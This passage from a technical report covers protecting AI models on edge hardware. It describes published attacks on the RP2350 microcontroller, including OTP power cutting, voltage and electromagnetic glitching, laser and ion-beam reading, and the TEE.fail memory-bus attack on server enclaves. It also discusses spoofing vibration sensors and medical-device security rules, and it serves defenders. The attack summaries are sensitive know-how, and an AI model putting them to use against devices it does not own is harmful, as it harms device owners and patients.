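Kurian and colleagues built a related defence that works on Edge TPUs already in use. They train several different but equally good versions of a layer and choose one at random for each inference. The chip can't make such choices, so for convolutions it computes every version, in random order, and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. With three versions of the first two layers of an EfficientNet model, inference took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%.

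The evaluation used a statistical test in which a score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. The defence lowered the peak score by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second. The evaluation did not measure how many more traces an attacker would need to recover the weights. In a smaller network with eight versions of each layer, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but the first layer's still reached 42 because the defence doesn't hide the user's input.

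## Industrial sensors built on microcontrollers

A vibration sensor on a factory motor can run a small neural network that detects when a bearing is starting to fail. The network usually runs on a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor, memory and connections to other parts. The whole model can fit inside this chip, so unlike on a phone, it doesn't have to cross the wires from a separate memory chip while it runs. But the sensor may have to work for years on one battery, which leaves little energy for security.

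### What a battery-powered sensor can afford

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, for example, costs between $0.80 and $1.10 in its smaller package, according to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. It runs at 150 MHz and has 520 kB of working memory. A model with 50,000 8-bit weights would take up 50 kB of that memory. One second of vibration data would take up another 24 kB if the sensor took 4,000 2-byte readings a second along each of three axes.

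Energy is scarcer than memory. A sensor with a 2,400 milliamp-hour battery that has to last five years, or about 43,800 hours, can draw 0.055 milliamps on average. If it draws 20 milliamps when active and almost nothing when asleep, it can be active for about ten seconds an hour. In that time it has to take readings, run the model and send the result, so a defence that doubled the time per inference would mean fewer checks or a shorter battery life.

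Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, which found that masking, obfuscation and TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, require too much computation for these chips. Secure boot and read-out locks remain practical. A read-out lock is a setting that prevents anyone from reading the chip's flash memory through the debug port and uses no extra energy.

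The RP2350 can decrypt its software with a masked version of the AES cipher, so the survey's conclusion may be too pessimistic for newer chips. However, the chip does this only at startup, whereas a masked neural network would need the extra computation that masking requires for every inference.

The standard RP2350 has no flash of its own, so a read-out lock wouldn't help. It protects software in a separate flash chip with encryption, as Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) describes:

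1. The chip copies a small decryption program and the encrypted software, which can include a model, into its working memory.
2. The boot ROM checks the signature on this copy.
3. The decryption program reads the key from one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, which nobody can erase, and decrypts the software.
4. It then locks the key until the next reset, so later software can't read it.

The unencrypted model never leaves the chip, which rules out bus probing. Checking the signature on the copy in working memory also stops an attacker from switching to a second flash chip after the check.

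Arm's TrustZone for microcontrollers can protect the model after start-up. It works much like TrustZone on a phone, but a program can switch between the secure and non-secure sides with a function call, without a second full operating system. A sensor maker could put the model on the secure side and the radio software on the non-secure side. Someone who broke into the radio software over the network could then send false reports but couldn't copy the weights.

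### A public contest to extract a secret

Raspberry Pi invited hackers to test these protections at the DEF CON conference in August 2024. It offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the RP2350's OTP memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, and the company paid each winner the full $20,000.

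Contestants prepared their own chips with software from the organisers. This software wrote a 128-bit secret into OTP memory, switched on secure boot, locked the chip and blocked non-secure code from reading the secret (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, *Security through Transparency*, 2025). In a sensor, OTP memory could hold the key that decrypts the model.

Aedan Cullen noticed that the OTP memory has its own power pin, so an attacker can cut its power separately. When the chip starts, it reads its security settings from this memory. It also reads a known value, 0x333333, to detect power faults. If an attacker cuts the power just after that read, the memory keeps returning the same value, and the chip uses it as its security settings. Those bits happen to disable the Arm cores and open the debug port. The chip then starts on its RISC-V cores, which lack TrustZone, and the attacker can read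 the secret through the debug port. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimates that the equipment would cost well under $1,000.

Marius Muench loaded unsigned code into the chip's memory over USB and requested an ordinary reboot. A voltage glitch made the processor skip one of two instructions, so it rebooted into the unsigned code. The chip's glitch detectors should have reset it, but Muench and colleagues explain that the detectors were calibrated for a 150 MHz clock and the USB bootloader uses a slower one. The project took Muench several months.

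Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the packaging and aimed a laser at the back of the chip. One pulse made the boot ROM check the signature on a genuine program elsewhere in memory, then run the attacker's program. The Oak Ridge profiles place opening a chip in A4, which assumes the attacker has a laboratory, but Courdesses built the laser equipment for less than €1,000, according to Keysight.

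**Reading the memory with an ion beam.** A team from the security company IOActive removed the upper layers of the RP2350 chip and scanned its one-time-programmable (OTP) memory with a focused ion beam. Bits set to 1 look brighter because they change how electric charge drains away. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, estimate that the attack takes one to two weeks of preparation on test chips, then one to two days for each target. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. If those one to two days meant 8 to 16 hours with an operator, reading a key would cost $3,200 to $9,600.

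The image shows two neighbouring bits as one spot, which is bright if either bit is 1. If one bit of each pair is blank, the spots reveal the key directly. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing the opposite value beside each bit, so that every pair contains a 1 and every spot is bright. A more precise version of the attack might still distinguish the two bits.

Hextree, the security firm that helped run the contest, found a fifth method in separate work for Raspberry Pi. Two electromagnetic pulses at the right moments stop the chip from locking part of its OTP memory, which an ordinary USB tool can then read. The glitch detectors can miss these pulses because they measure only four places on the chip, and a small coil can disturb an area between those places.

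| Method | Equipment | Physical changes to the chip | Fixed in the A4 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting OTP power | Voltage glitching tools, well under $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Glitching a reboot | Inexpensive voltage glitching tools | No | Yes |
| Laser | Home-made, under €1,000 | Packaging partly removed | Yes |
| Ion beam | Rented, $200 to $600 an hour | Upper layers removed, which destroys the chip | No |
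| Two electromagnetic pulses | Pulse generator and coil | No | Yes |

These attacks all require physical access, and none relies on a software bug alone. The contest therefore gives some reassurance about attackers who can reach a sensor only through its network. Someone who buys a sensor to copy its model has a large advantage over the contestants, because the winners have published their methods. Keysight adds that a small circuit costing less than $100 could automate the voltage attacks.

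### The revised chip and other microcontrollers

Raspberry Pi released the A4 revision at the end of July 2025. It corrected the boot ROM and the circuits around the OTP memory by changing the wiring layers of newly made chips. The company stopped making the original version, A2, and withdrew its remaining stock of the chip, but boards already built with it stayed on sale. In *Raspberry Pi Pico 2 Silicon Revision*, a thread on the electronics retailer SparkFun's forum, a buyer reports receiving two boards with A2 chips more than a year after the A4 appeared.

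A second contest offers $20,000 for recovering the key of the chip's masked AES software through a side channel. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the organisers switched off the random ordering that also protects the key and later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. That nobody had won by then was modest evidence that the software resists such attacks. In its own tests, the company could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but couldn't use this leak to find a real key.

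The first contest also led Raspberry Pi to lower its estimate of how hard it is to cause several faults in one attempt. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi had already shown that this was feasible on other microcontrollers in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (2023). They attacked four chips with TrustZone, two of which had specific defences against fault injection. Their equipment caused four successful voltage faults in a row within about a day on average. If each fault had 1,000 possible timings, testing every combination would take 10<sup>12</sup> attempts, so they developed a search method that doesn't need to test them all.

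A new chip revision doesn't always stop fault injection attacks either. Espressif introduced the third version of its ESP32, a popular wireless microcontroller without TrustZone, because earlier versions were vulnerable to them. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues then bypassed the new version's secure boot and flash encryption with a single electromagnetic pulse.

### Accurate measurements of a false situation

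An attacker may be able to falsify a sensor's report without tampering with its chip. Attestation can show that the sensor is genuine and runs approved software, but not that it is still attached to the right motor or that the vibration it measures comes from the bearing.

A crack in a bearing's outer ring produces a small knock whenever a ball rolls over it. If the balls press straight outwards, the number of knocks per second is

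*f* = (*n*/2) × *r* × (1 − *d*/*D*)

where *n* is the number of balls, *r* the number of shaft turns per second, *d* the diameter of a ball and *D* the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres travel. With nine balls, 30 turns a second and balls one fifth as wide as that circle, *f* is 4.5 × 30 × 0.8, or 108 knocks a second. A model that predicts bearing failure would probably learn to recognise this pattern.

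Someone could therefore cause a false alarm by clamping a small device to the motor that knocks 108 times a second. Putting rubber under the sensor or moving it to a healthy motor could hide a real fault. If the sensor also measures temperature, a heater could imitate an overheating bearing. In each case, the enclave would process the readings correctly and the signature on the report would be valid.

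In the Oak Ridge profiles, this attacker is A1, who can only choose the model's inputs. Oesch and colleagues include sensor stimuli among those inputs. A more skilled attacker could disconnect the accelerometer, which measures vibration, and connect a circuit that replays an old recording. TrustZone can stop non-secure software from changing the readings, but it can't detect this replacement unless the accelerometer authenticates itself.

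The factory needs independent evidence to catch such attacks. It could compare the report with the motor's power consumption or with readings from a second sensor elsewhere on the machine. The attacker would then have to falsify both consistently. A photograph and a numbered seal would help a technician see that someone has moved the sensor. These checks also catch mistakes, such as fitting a sensor to the wrong motor.

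### One captured sensor and the rest of the fleet

If a company sells thousands of sensors with the same model, an attacker who extracts it from one can design inputs that fool all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested a defence called VeilNN that gives each device a slightly different model. (The Zhang behind TEESlice, the split design for phones, is a different researcher.)

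VeilNN changes the original model in three ways:

1. It adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out. For example, two neurons might both produce 4 and have outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5, so together they contribute nothing.
2. It changes the weights slightly. The cancellation is then no longer exact, which makes the added neurons harder to find and remove.
3. It adds, splits and merges layers, so the models also differ in structure.

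The first and third steps are meant to leave the model's answers unchanged. An input that fooled the original model would still fool a version with only those changes, so the protection against such inputs has to come mainly from the second step, which also makes the model less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence by creating misleading inputs using one device's model and trying them on the other devices' models. The table shows how many of these inputs failed as the attacks grew stronger.

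| Defence | Attacks that failed on other devices |
|---|---|
| Training the model on misleading inputs | 0% |
| Adding random layers | At most 5.19%, and 0.78% if the attacker had ten tries |
| Retraining a separate model | 44.29%, falling to 29.83% |
| VeilNN | 56.92%, falling to 35.29% |

An average of 49.19% of attacks failed against VeilNN at the recommended settings, across five kinds of attack, and the highest failure rate was 81.19%. The paper's conclusion calls this average a reduction in the attacks' success rate, but it is the share of attacks that failed, so an attack on 1,000 sensors would still fool about 500. The models' performance on their normal task differed from the original's by 3.29% on average.

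Zhang and colleagues tested only image models, and attack success rates could be quite different for a vibration sensor. An attacker can change an image one pixel at a time, but producing a precise vibration through a motor's metal housing is harder.

The original model also needs strong protection. Attackers who had it succeeded 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for those who had only one device's version. Someone who captures several sensors might compare their models and get closer to the original, so Oesch and colleagues want researchers to measure how the protection changes with the number of captured devices. They also note that the company has to test and update every version, which is a lot of work for a product built around a one-dollar chip.

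#### Locks and watermarks

A hardware-locked model works correctly only on a device that has the right key, so a copy run without the key would give mostly wrong answers. For instance, each bit of the key could determine whether the device reverses the sign of one neuron's result.

Oesch and colleagues describe an attack that recovered information about such a model's key without reading the key from the hardware. The attacker had the locked weights and the architecture, and could send inputs to a working device and see its output scores. A lock is weak if an attacker can work out the key one bit at a time. Guessing a whole 128-bit key could take 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, but testing each bit separately would take at most 256. A sensor that reports only "healthy" or "worn" reveals less than one that reports exact scores. Even with a perfect lock, someone could query a working sensor many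 times and train an imitation on its answers.

A watermark helps the owner prove that a model was stolen. One method writes a pattern into the weights, and another trains the model to give chosen answers to secret inputs. A sensor company might use 20 artificial vibration patterns and assign each a random answer, "healthy" or "worn". If an unrelated model were equally likely to give either answer, its chance of matching all 20 would be about one in a million.

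A watermark shared by all the sensors identifies the company, and a different one on each sensor can also identify the device the model leaked from. Attackers may try to remove the mark by training the model further or comparing several copies. A watermark also doesn't help if the thief keeps the model private, for example to monitor machines in their own factory.

#### Separate keys

Raspberry Pi recommends giving each device its own keys, so that breaking into one device doesn't expose the secrets on all of them. With separate identity keys, an attacker who extracts one can send false reports in that sensor's name but can't impersonate the others. The company can then revoke the stolen key without disconnecting the whole fleet.

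Giving each sensor its own key doesn't protect a model that all the sensors share. If 10,000 sensors store the same weights under 10,000 different keys, an attacker needs only one of the keys to get the weights.

Security also depends on the keys and passwords on the company's own systems. Oesch and colleagues cite Verkada, a security camera company whose weak passwords and poor network controls let hackers into 150,000 customer cameras in 2021. They recommend that no device be able to sign software for the rest of the fleet. To detect malicious software that has a valid signature, they suggest sending devices test inputs with known answers. This can reveal a faulty model, but a compromised device may detect the tests and return the correct answers.

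### Cryptography fixed in the chip

A factory may keep a sensor for ten years or more, and the sensor's boot ROM will still use the cryptography the chipmaker chose before manufacture. The RP2350's boot ROM checks software with the SHA-256 hash function and ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. If someone found a way to forge ECDSA signatures, they could make software that the chip accepts without glitching it. If the sensors install updates over a network, the attacker might not need to visit the factory.

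On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the RP2350's are among them.

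| Where a practical weakness might be | What an attacker could do | Would a software update help? |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Sign software that the boot ROM accepts | Only against remote attackers |
| SHA-256 | Possibly swap in other software under a valid signature | Only against remote attackers |
| AES | Decrypt a model copied from flash | Yes, but not for copies already taken |
| Key exchange for network connections | Read or alter traffic | Yes, but not for recorded traffic |

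An update could make the sensor's running software also require a post-quantum signature before saving any new version, which would stop an attacker who could forge only ECDSA signatures. ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, needs at least 2,420 bytes for a signature, compared with 64 for ECDSA on this chip, but that still fits easily in 520 kB. Someone holding the sensor could bypass the new check by writing to the flash chip directly, because the boot ROM would still accept ECDSA signatures.

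The AES program is easier to replace because it is stored in flash, not in the boot ROM. Companies designing sensors now can reduce the risk by choosing a chip whose boot ROM also supports a post-quantum signature.

Cryptography built permanently into a chip can also fail because the chip uses it incorrectly. Some industrial devices use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. Oesch and colleagues cite Starbleed, a 2020 attack on two older families of Xilinx FPGAs that let attackers read and alter their encrypted configurations. The flaw was in the silicon, and attackers needed only access to the interface that loads the configuration.

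### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including industrial sensors. Its requirements take effect in stages.

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They have 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. This duty also covers products already on the market.
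- From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks before selling it. They have to deliver it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect its data and software, and provide security updates. The support period has to reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter.

Sensors that reach the EU market before the second date are exempt from the main requirements unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially.

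The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". It doesn't specifically require resistance to glitching. A manufacturer could argue that nobody will set up a laser in a guarded factory, but that argument is weaker for a sensor on an unattended pump beside a road. A company that still uses the A2 version of the RP2350 would have to consider that version's published flaws in the risk assessment.

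The Act mainly protects the people and businesses that use a product. A manufacturer that fears a rival will copy its model has to decide for itself how much protection to buy. But a flaw that exposes the model's key may also let an attacker install unauthorized software, and then the Act becomes relevant. If the flaw is in the boot ROM and the manufacturer can't make the sensor comply with the Act again, it may have to withdraw or recall the sensor.

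## AI medical devices in hospitals and homes

Products covered by the EU's medical-device regulations are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, as Espinosa notes in *The EU MDR & IVDR Cybersecurity Guide*. Their own rules put patient safety first, which changes what counts as good security. If a factory sensor shuts down after detecting an attack, its owner loses some data, but a heart monitor that does the same may leave a patient without an alarm.

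### A polyp detector in the endoscopy room

GI Genius is an AI system that helps doctors find polyps, growths in the colon that can become cancerous, during a colonoscopy. Cosmo develops and makes it, according to NVIDIA's *Medtronic Launched Next Generation of GI Genius Module*, and Medtronic, a medical-device company, markets it. According to Medtronic's *GI Genius™ intelligent endoscopy module*, it received European approval in 2019, the first for an AI system of this kind.

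The model runs in a box, the Module 300, which sits between the endoscope's video processor and the monitor. According to *GI Genius™ Module 300 (GGM300-US);ColonPRO™ US (CPRO403S-US)*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the US clearance documents from May 2026, the box delays the live picture by 29 microseconds, draws a green square around anything that looks like a lesion, and plays a short sound. An earlier Innolitics record lists the hardware as an Nvidia IGX Orin computer, a custom video card and a power supply. The computer runs Ubuntu 22.04, a common version of Linux.

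In a hospital, doctors, nurses, technicians and service engineers all have physical access to the device, while patients are near it only during the procedure. Anyone who buys a used one can open it and work on it for as long as they like, which puts them in Oak Ridge profile A3 (device capture). Patients and their families can do the same with a device they use at home.

The May 2026 clearance allows the box to run non-medical software from Cosmo or other companies, such as reporting tools, in separate containers alongside the polyp detector. Users and authorised third parties can also now connect through its network and USB ports, which only the manufacturer used before. Cosmo decides which containers are available and gives the polyp detector priority.

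Cosmo has published little about the module's security. Its summary reports tests showing that outside connections can't control or modify the medical software. According to the summary, "software architecture controls, access limitations, and security monitoring measures" keep the containers separate. The summary doesn't mention secure boot, encryption of the model or an enclave, but the module may still have them, because manufacturers usually give regulators more detail than they publish.

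Containers normally share one operating-system kernel, so someone who took over the kernel could probably read or change the polyp detector. An enclave could prevent that. The enclave would be more useful if the box ran models from several companies, because each company would have a reason to hide its model from the others. Medtronic's *AI Access™ platform* presents running models from several companies as a future aim.

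### Which harms matter most

The most serious harm to patients usually comes from altered results. In tests on 150 videos, GI Genius detected 88% of lesions. If an attacker changed the model so that it detected only 80%, it would miss 20 lesions in every 100 instead of 12. The doctor might spot some of these without help, but nobody has a record of the lesions that both miss, so the change could go unnoticed for a long time.

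Loss of service is easier to notice, and how serious it is depends on the device. A doctor can finish a colonoscopy without the green squares, as long as the picture still reaches the monitor. A heart monitor that stops working could delay treatment for a cardiac arrest.

Exposing patient data can cause lasting harm, but it doesn't usually interfere with treatment. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety, and leaves it to privacy laws such as HIPAA. Attackers can sometimes get this data without breaking into the device, since researchers have reconstructed input images from an accelerator's emissions.

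Model theft matters least to the patient, though Cosmo might well rank it higher. The FDA does not consider business risks when it assesses safety and effectiveness, but it does want manufacturers to keep data secret if disclosure could lead to patient harm, and gives cryptographic keys as an example. Model weights might qualify because they help an attacker fool the model. To fool a polyp detector, though, the attacker would also have to alter the video before it reaches the device. Someone who can do that may find it easier to remove the green squares that mark suspected polyps from the output video.

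| Harm | What an enclave can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered results | Stop other software from changing the model | Changes to the video before it enters or to the markers after they leave |
| Loss of service | Very little | The operating system can refuse to run the enclave |
| Exposed patient data | Protect data during processing | Recordings and passwords stored elsewhere on the device |
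| Copied model | Hide the weights from other software | Many physical attacks |

An enclave therefore protects best against the harm that matters least to the patient. It also helps protect against altered results, but signed software and a check each time the device starts address much of that risk without an enclave.

### What US and European rules ask for

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, counting a USB or serial port even if only a service engineer uses it.

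The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It must release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The law does not mention secure boot, keys, physical access or enclaves.

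The FDA's guidance, in force since 3 February 2026, fills in much of this detail:

- **Secure boot.** The device should check that software, firmware and settings are authentic before using them.
- **Updates.** The manufacturer should sign updates and their version numbers. The device should refuse to return to an older version unless safety absolutely requires it.
- **Keys.** Breaking into one device completely should not reveal the keys of others. The FDA warns against storing a master key on the device or using serial numbers as keys.
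- **Physical access.** The manufacturer should disable or restrict debug ports before delivery, and put tamper-evident seals on the case and sensitive ports.

These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way. They still matter because the FDA can reject a device whose security is inadequate. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency would probably refuse clearance if the manufacturer couldn't show that the software was safe.

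The guidance lists enclaves, along with ordinary process isolation and virtual machines, as examples of ways to limit the damage after an attacker has broken into part of a device. It also recommends hardware-based security "when possible", which could include an enclave or a separate security chip.

Europe's Medical Device Regulation is more general. CyberCompass' *Medical Device Regulation (MDR) Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* quotes its main requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and set minimum IT security requirements, including protection against unauthorised access.

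MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), from a group representing the EU's member states, gives more detailed advice but isn't binding either. Its indicative list of 18 security capabilities includes security upgrades, authentication and physical locks, but neither secure boot nor an enclave. If enclaves became normal in medical devices, the "state of the art" requirement could make it harder for a manufacturer to justify leaving one out.

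Neither the US nor the EU currently requires an enclave. RegDesk reports that a December 2025 proposal would explicitly include cybersecurity in the EU's general safety requirements.

Such rules also can't reasonably require one company to resist every attacker. The *Letter on cybersecurity* (2026) from Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, argues that manufacturers can't match the resources of hostile states and that governments should take part in the defence.

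### Tamper response on a heart monitor

Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who triggers this on purpose may be able to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment.

A bedside monitor might use a secret model to recognise dangerous heart rhythms. It could store the model encrypted, with a security chip that erases the key if its sensors detect that the case has been opened or the voltage has left its normal range. Someone who bought the monitor and opened it to copy the model would get only ciphertext. But if a sensor went off while a patient was attached, the monitor couldn't load the model the next time it started. If the chip also cleared the working memory, the analysis would stop immediately.

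A monitor can lose its model without an attack. In a hospital group with 10,000 monitors, if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a false alarm from a fall, a repair or a failing battery, about ten would lose their model each year.

An attacker at the bedside could do more harm by triggering key erasure than by unplugging the monitor. A nurse can plug it back in within seconds, but restoring an erased key may require the manufacturer. A remote attack could be much worse. If an attacker could set off a monitor's voltage sensor from software, with a method like CLKSCREW or Plundervolt, they might disable many monitors at once over the hospital's network.

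European and US guidance both recognise that security can conflict with patient care. The MDCG notes that emergency staff must be able to access an implanted cardiac device without restrictions, although the device needs strong security the rest of the time. It also says that a screen showing vital signs should never go blank to protect privacy. The FDA asks manufacturers to weigh benefits and risks before letting a security event affect a device's normal operation.

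| Response to tampering | Effect on the model's secrecy | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event and warn staff | No added protection | Monitoring continues |
| Erase the key only if no patient is attached | Protection fails if the attacker imitates a heartbeat | Monitoring continues |
| Erase the key but keep simple alarms | Strong, if the sensors detect the attack | Patient loses the model's analysis |
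| Erase the key and shut down | Strong, if the sensors detect the attack | Patient loses all monitoring |

For most monitors, the best compromise is probably to keep simple alarms working after the key is erased. An alarm for a heart rate below 40 or above 130, for example, doesn't need a secret model. The manufacturer would have to design these alarms to run separately, without the key, and have the monitor alert staff that its other functions have stopped.

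If a device waits for the patient to be disconnected before it responds to tampering, an attacker can easily delay the response by imitating a heartbeat with a cheap signal generator. The electromagnetic attack on MediaTek's phone chip took only minutes once the equipment was ready, so a grace period of an hour could be long enough for an attacker to steal the model.

In some devices the model keeps the patient safe, and no simpler function can replace it. For these devices, the manufacturer should leave the key in place, warn the staff, and accept that someone may eventually copy the model.

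### Devices that can't be attested

A device without a network connection can't send an attestation report to its manufacturer. The manufacturer then doesn't know the device's state, but has no evidence of tampering. The cause of the lost connection will usually be a broken router or a patient who is travelling.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part of a system can work on its own when communications fail, including for long periods. This would allow a device to keep working without attestation.

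The simplest approach is to check the device locally. The security chip keeps the model's key and releases it only if the start-up measurements match approved software. This works offline indefinitely and stops someone from loading the model under altered software. But the manufacturer can't withdraw the key after learning of a flaw in the approved version.

A time limit partly solves this. The device might receive permission to use the key for 30 days and renew that permission whenever it connects. If the manufacturer discovered a flaw the day after a renewal, an offline device could keep using the key for another 29 days. A patient who spent 31 days without a connection would lose access to the model, even if nothing was wrong. The device also needs a clock that an attacker can't turn back.

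The right response when the limit expires depends on the device. GI Genius could stop marking polyps, because the doctor can continue without it. A heart monitor should keep analysing the patient's rhythm and display a warning. Until someone has checked the monitor, it could refuse new software, new models and commands from other devices, since these can usually wait.

A hospital can avoid some of these interruptions by running its own verifier, so that attestation still works when the internet connection fails. The manufacturer would have to either trust the hospital to run the verifier honestly or put the verifier in an enclave too. A local verifier is less realistic for a device at home.

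A device that fails a check needs stricter treatment than one that is offline. It could go back to a stored copy of the last approved software, if that copy has no known serious flaws. If neither version passes, showing the raw heart trace may be better than turning off the screen, as long as staff know they can't rely on the automatic analysis.

### What second-hand devices still contain

Hospitals sell old equipment, and the next owner can open it without getting past guards or staff. Heiland and McGuire bought 13 used infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's bloodstream, on eBay and similar markets and examined them. The security company Rapid7 published their study, *Security Implications from Improper De-acquisition of Medical Infusion Pumps*, in August 2023.

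| Finding | Pumps, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Key to a hospital's Wi-Fi network | 8 |
| Username and password for a hospital's Windows network | 1 |
| Neither reported | 4 |

Rapid7 announced in 2023 that every pump had problems that could compromise its former owner's network, but the full study reports login details on only nine. Heiland and McGuire didn't test the passwords, but they looked up the Wi-Fi network names in a public database and found that US medical organisations were still using them. Hospitals often keep the same Wi-Fi password for years because changing it means updating every device, so many of the passwords probably still worked.

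The study describes methods for three brands, using equipment that costs less than a few hundred dollars:

- On an Alaris pump, they removed a small cover and took out a memory card that contained the Wi-Fi password in plain text. Later software no longer put the password on the card but still kept it in a flash chip, which they could unsolder and read.
- On a Baxter pump, they connected wires to the processor's debug port and copied the whole flash memory. The pump also sent its Wi-Fi key to its removable battery pack at every start, so a discarded battery could expose the network too.
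- On a Hospira pump, they found a serial connector that gave them full control of the operating system without removing any chips.

Heiland and McGuire's sample of thirteen pumps was too small and too informally chosen to estimate how many used medical devices contain such data. The pumps from all three brands were also out of production, and none of the findings concerned AI models. However, the same methods would work for copying an AI model if the manufacturer stored it without encryption and left the debug port open.

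Hospitals may struggle to wipe their equipment even if they want to. Baxter had published a procedure, and Heiland and McGuire confirmed that it worked. Alaris's instructions were available only to customers with a support contract. Heiland and McGuire couldn't find a single procedure that removed everything from the Hospira pump.

The FDA now recommends that manufacturers explain how to remove "sensitive, confidential, and proprietary data and software" before disposal. That would include a proprietary model. In Europe, the MDCG expects hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions for taking a device out of service.

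Key erasure is much more useful at this stage than during treatment, because no patient depends on the device. If a device encrypts its passwords, patient records and model with device-bound keys, a technician can make all of them unreadable by erasing those keys. This takes seconds, even if the flash memory is large, and also works on copies of the flash. The technician has to do it before the sale, because otherwise the buyer gets a working device that still decrypts its data every time it starts.

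## Server enclaves opened through the memory bus

The infusion pumps that Heiland and McGuire bought had little protection against someone who could open the case. Server enclaves are much stronger. They encrypt what they keep in main memory, which TrustZone doesn't do, and they can attest their software to a remote party. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts secrets from the newest of these enclaves with home-made equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

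The attack works on Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. The team used fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

### An interposer for under $1,000

A server's memory modules plug into slots on the main board. An interposer fits between a module and its slot, passes the signals on, and sends a copy to a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals.

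Earlier work put the price of a setup for recording memory bus traffic at about $170,000, a figure that goes back to the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues. Their attack, Membuster, could record which memory addresses an enclave used because the processor sends them unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted data itself, on the faster DDR5 memory of current servers, for less than $1,000. They used second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser that was not designed for DDR5.

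The interposer isn't enough by itself, and the operating system has to help in three ways:

1. Intel's processors need at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before they will switch on SGX or TDX. The interposer reads one channel. The team worked out which addresses belong to which module and changed the operating system's kernel so that the interesting data landed on the channel they were watching.
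2. The processor keeps recently used data in its caches, out of the interposer's reach. The team flushed the caches to force the data out to memory.
3. The operating system controls the enclave's progress closely enough for the attacker to match each recording to a step of the program.

An attacker who owns the server already controls the kernel, but a dishonest technician in a data centre would need to gain that control and spend a few minutes alone with the machine. Schneier (2025) calls it a three-minute attack in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes. Neither figure can include the time needed to build the interposer.

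### Why repeated data gives repeated ciphertext

These processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. For a block *P* at address *a*, the ciphertext is

*C* = *E*<sub>K</sub>(*P* ⊕ *T*<sub>a</sub>) ⊕ *T*<sub>a</sub>

where *E*<sub>K</sub> is AES encryption under a secret key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and *T*<sub>a</sub> is a secret value that the processor calculates from the address. The address makes equal data look different in different places. But nothing in the formula changes over time while the key stays the same, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. It doesn't tell an observer what the data is, only when it repeats.

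Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, avoided this by changing *T* at every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave that up to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. Using a fresh value at every write requires a counter for each block of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB of counters, which the processor would have to fetch and check as it worked.

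Repetition helps an attacker only if the data has few possible values. A 16-byte block of a model holds eight 16-bit weights, which allows up to 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, far too many to list. Programs that sign messages are a much easier target than models.

### A signing key, piece by piece

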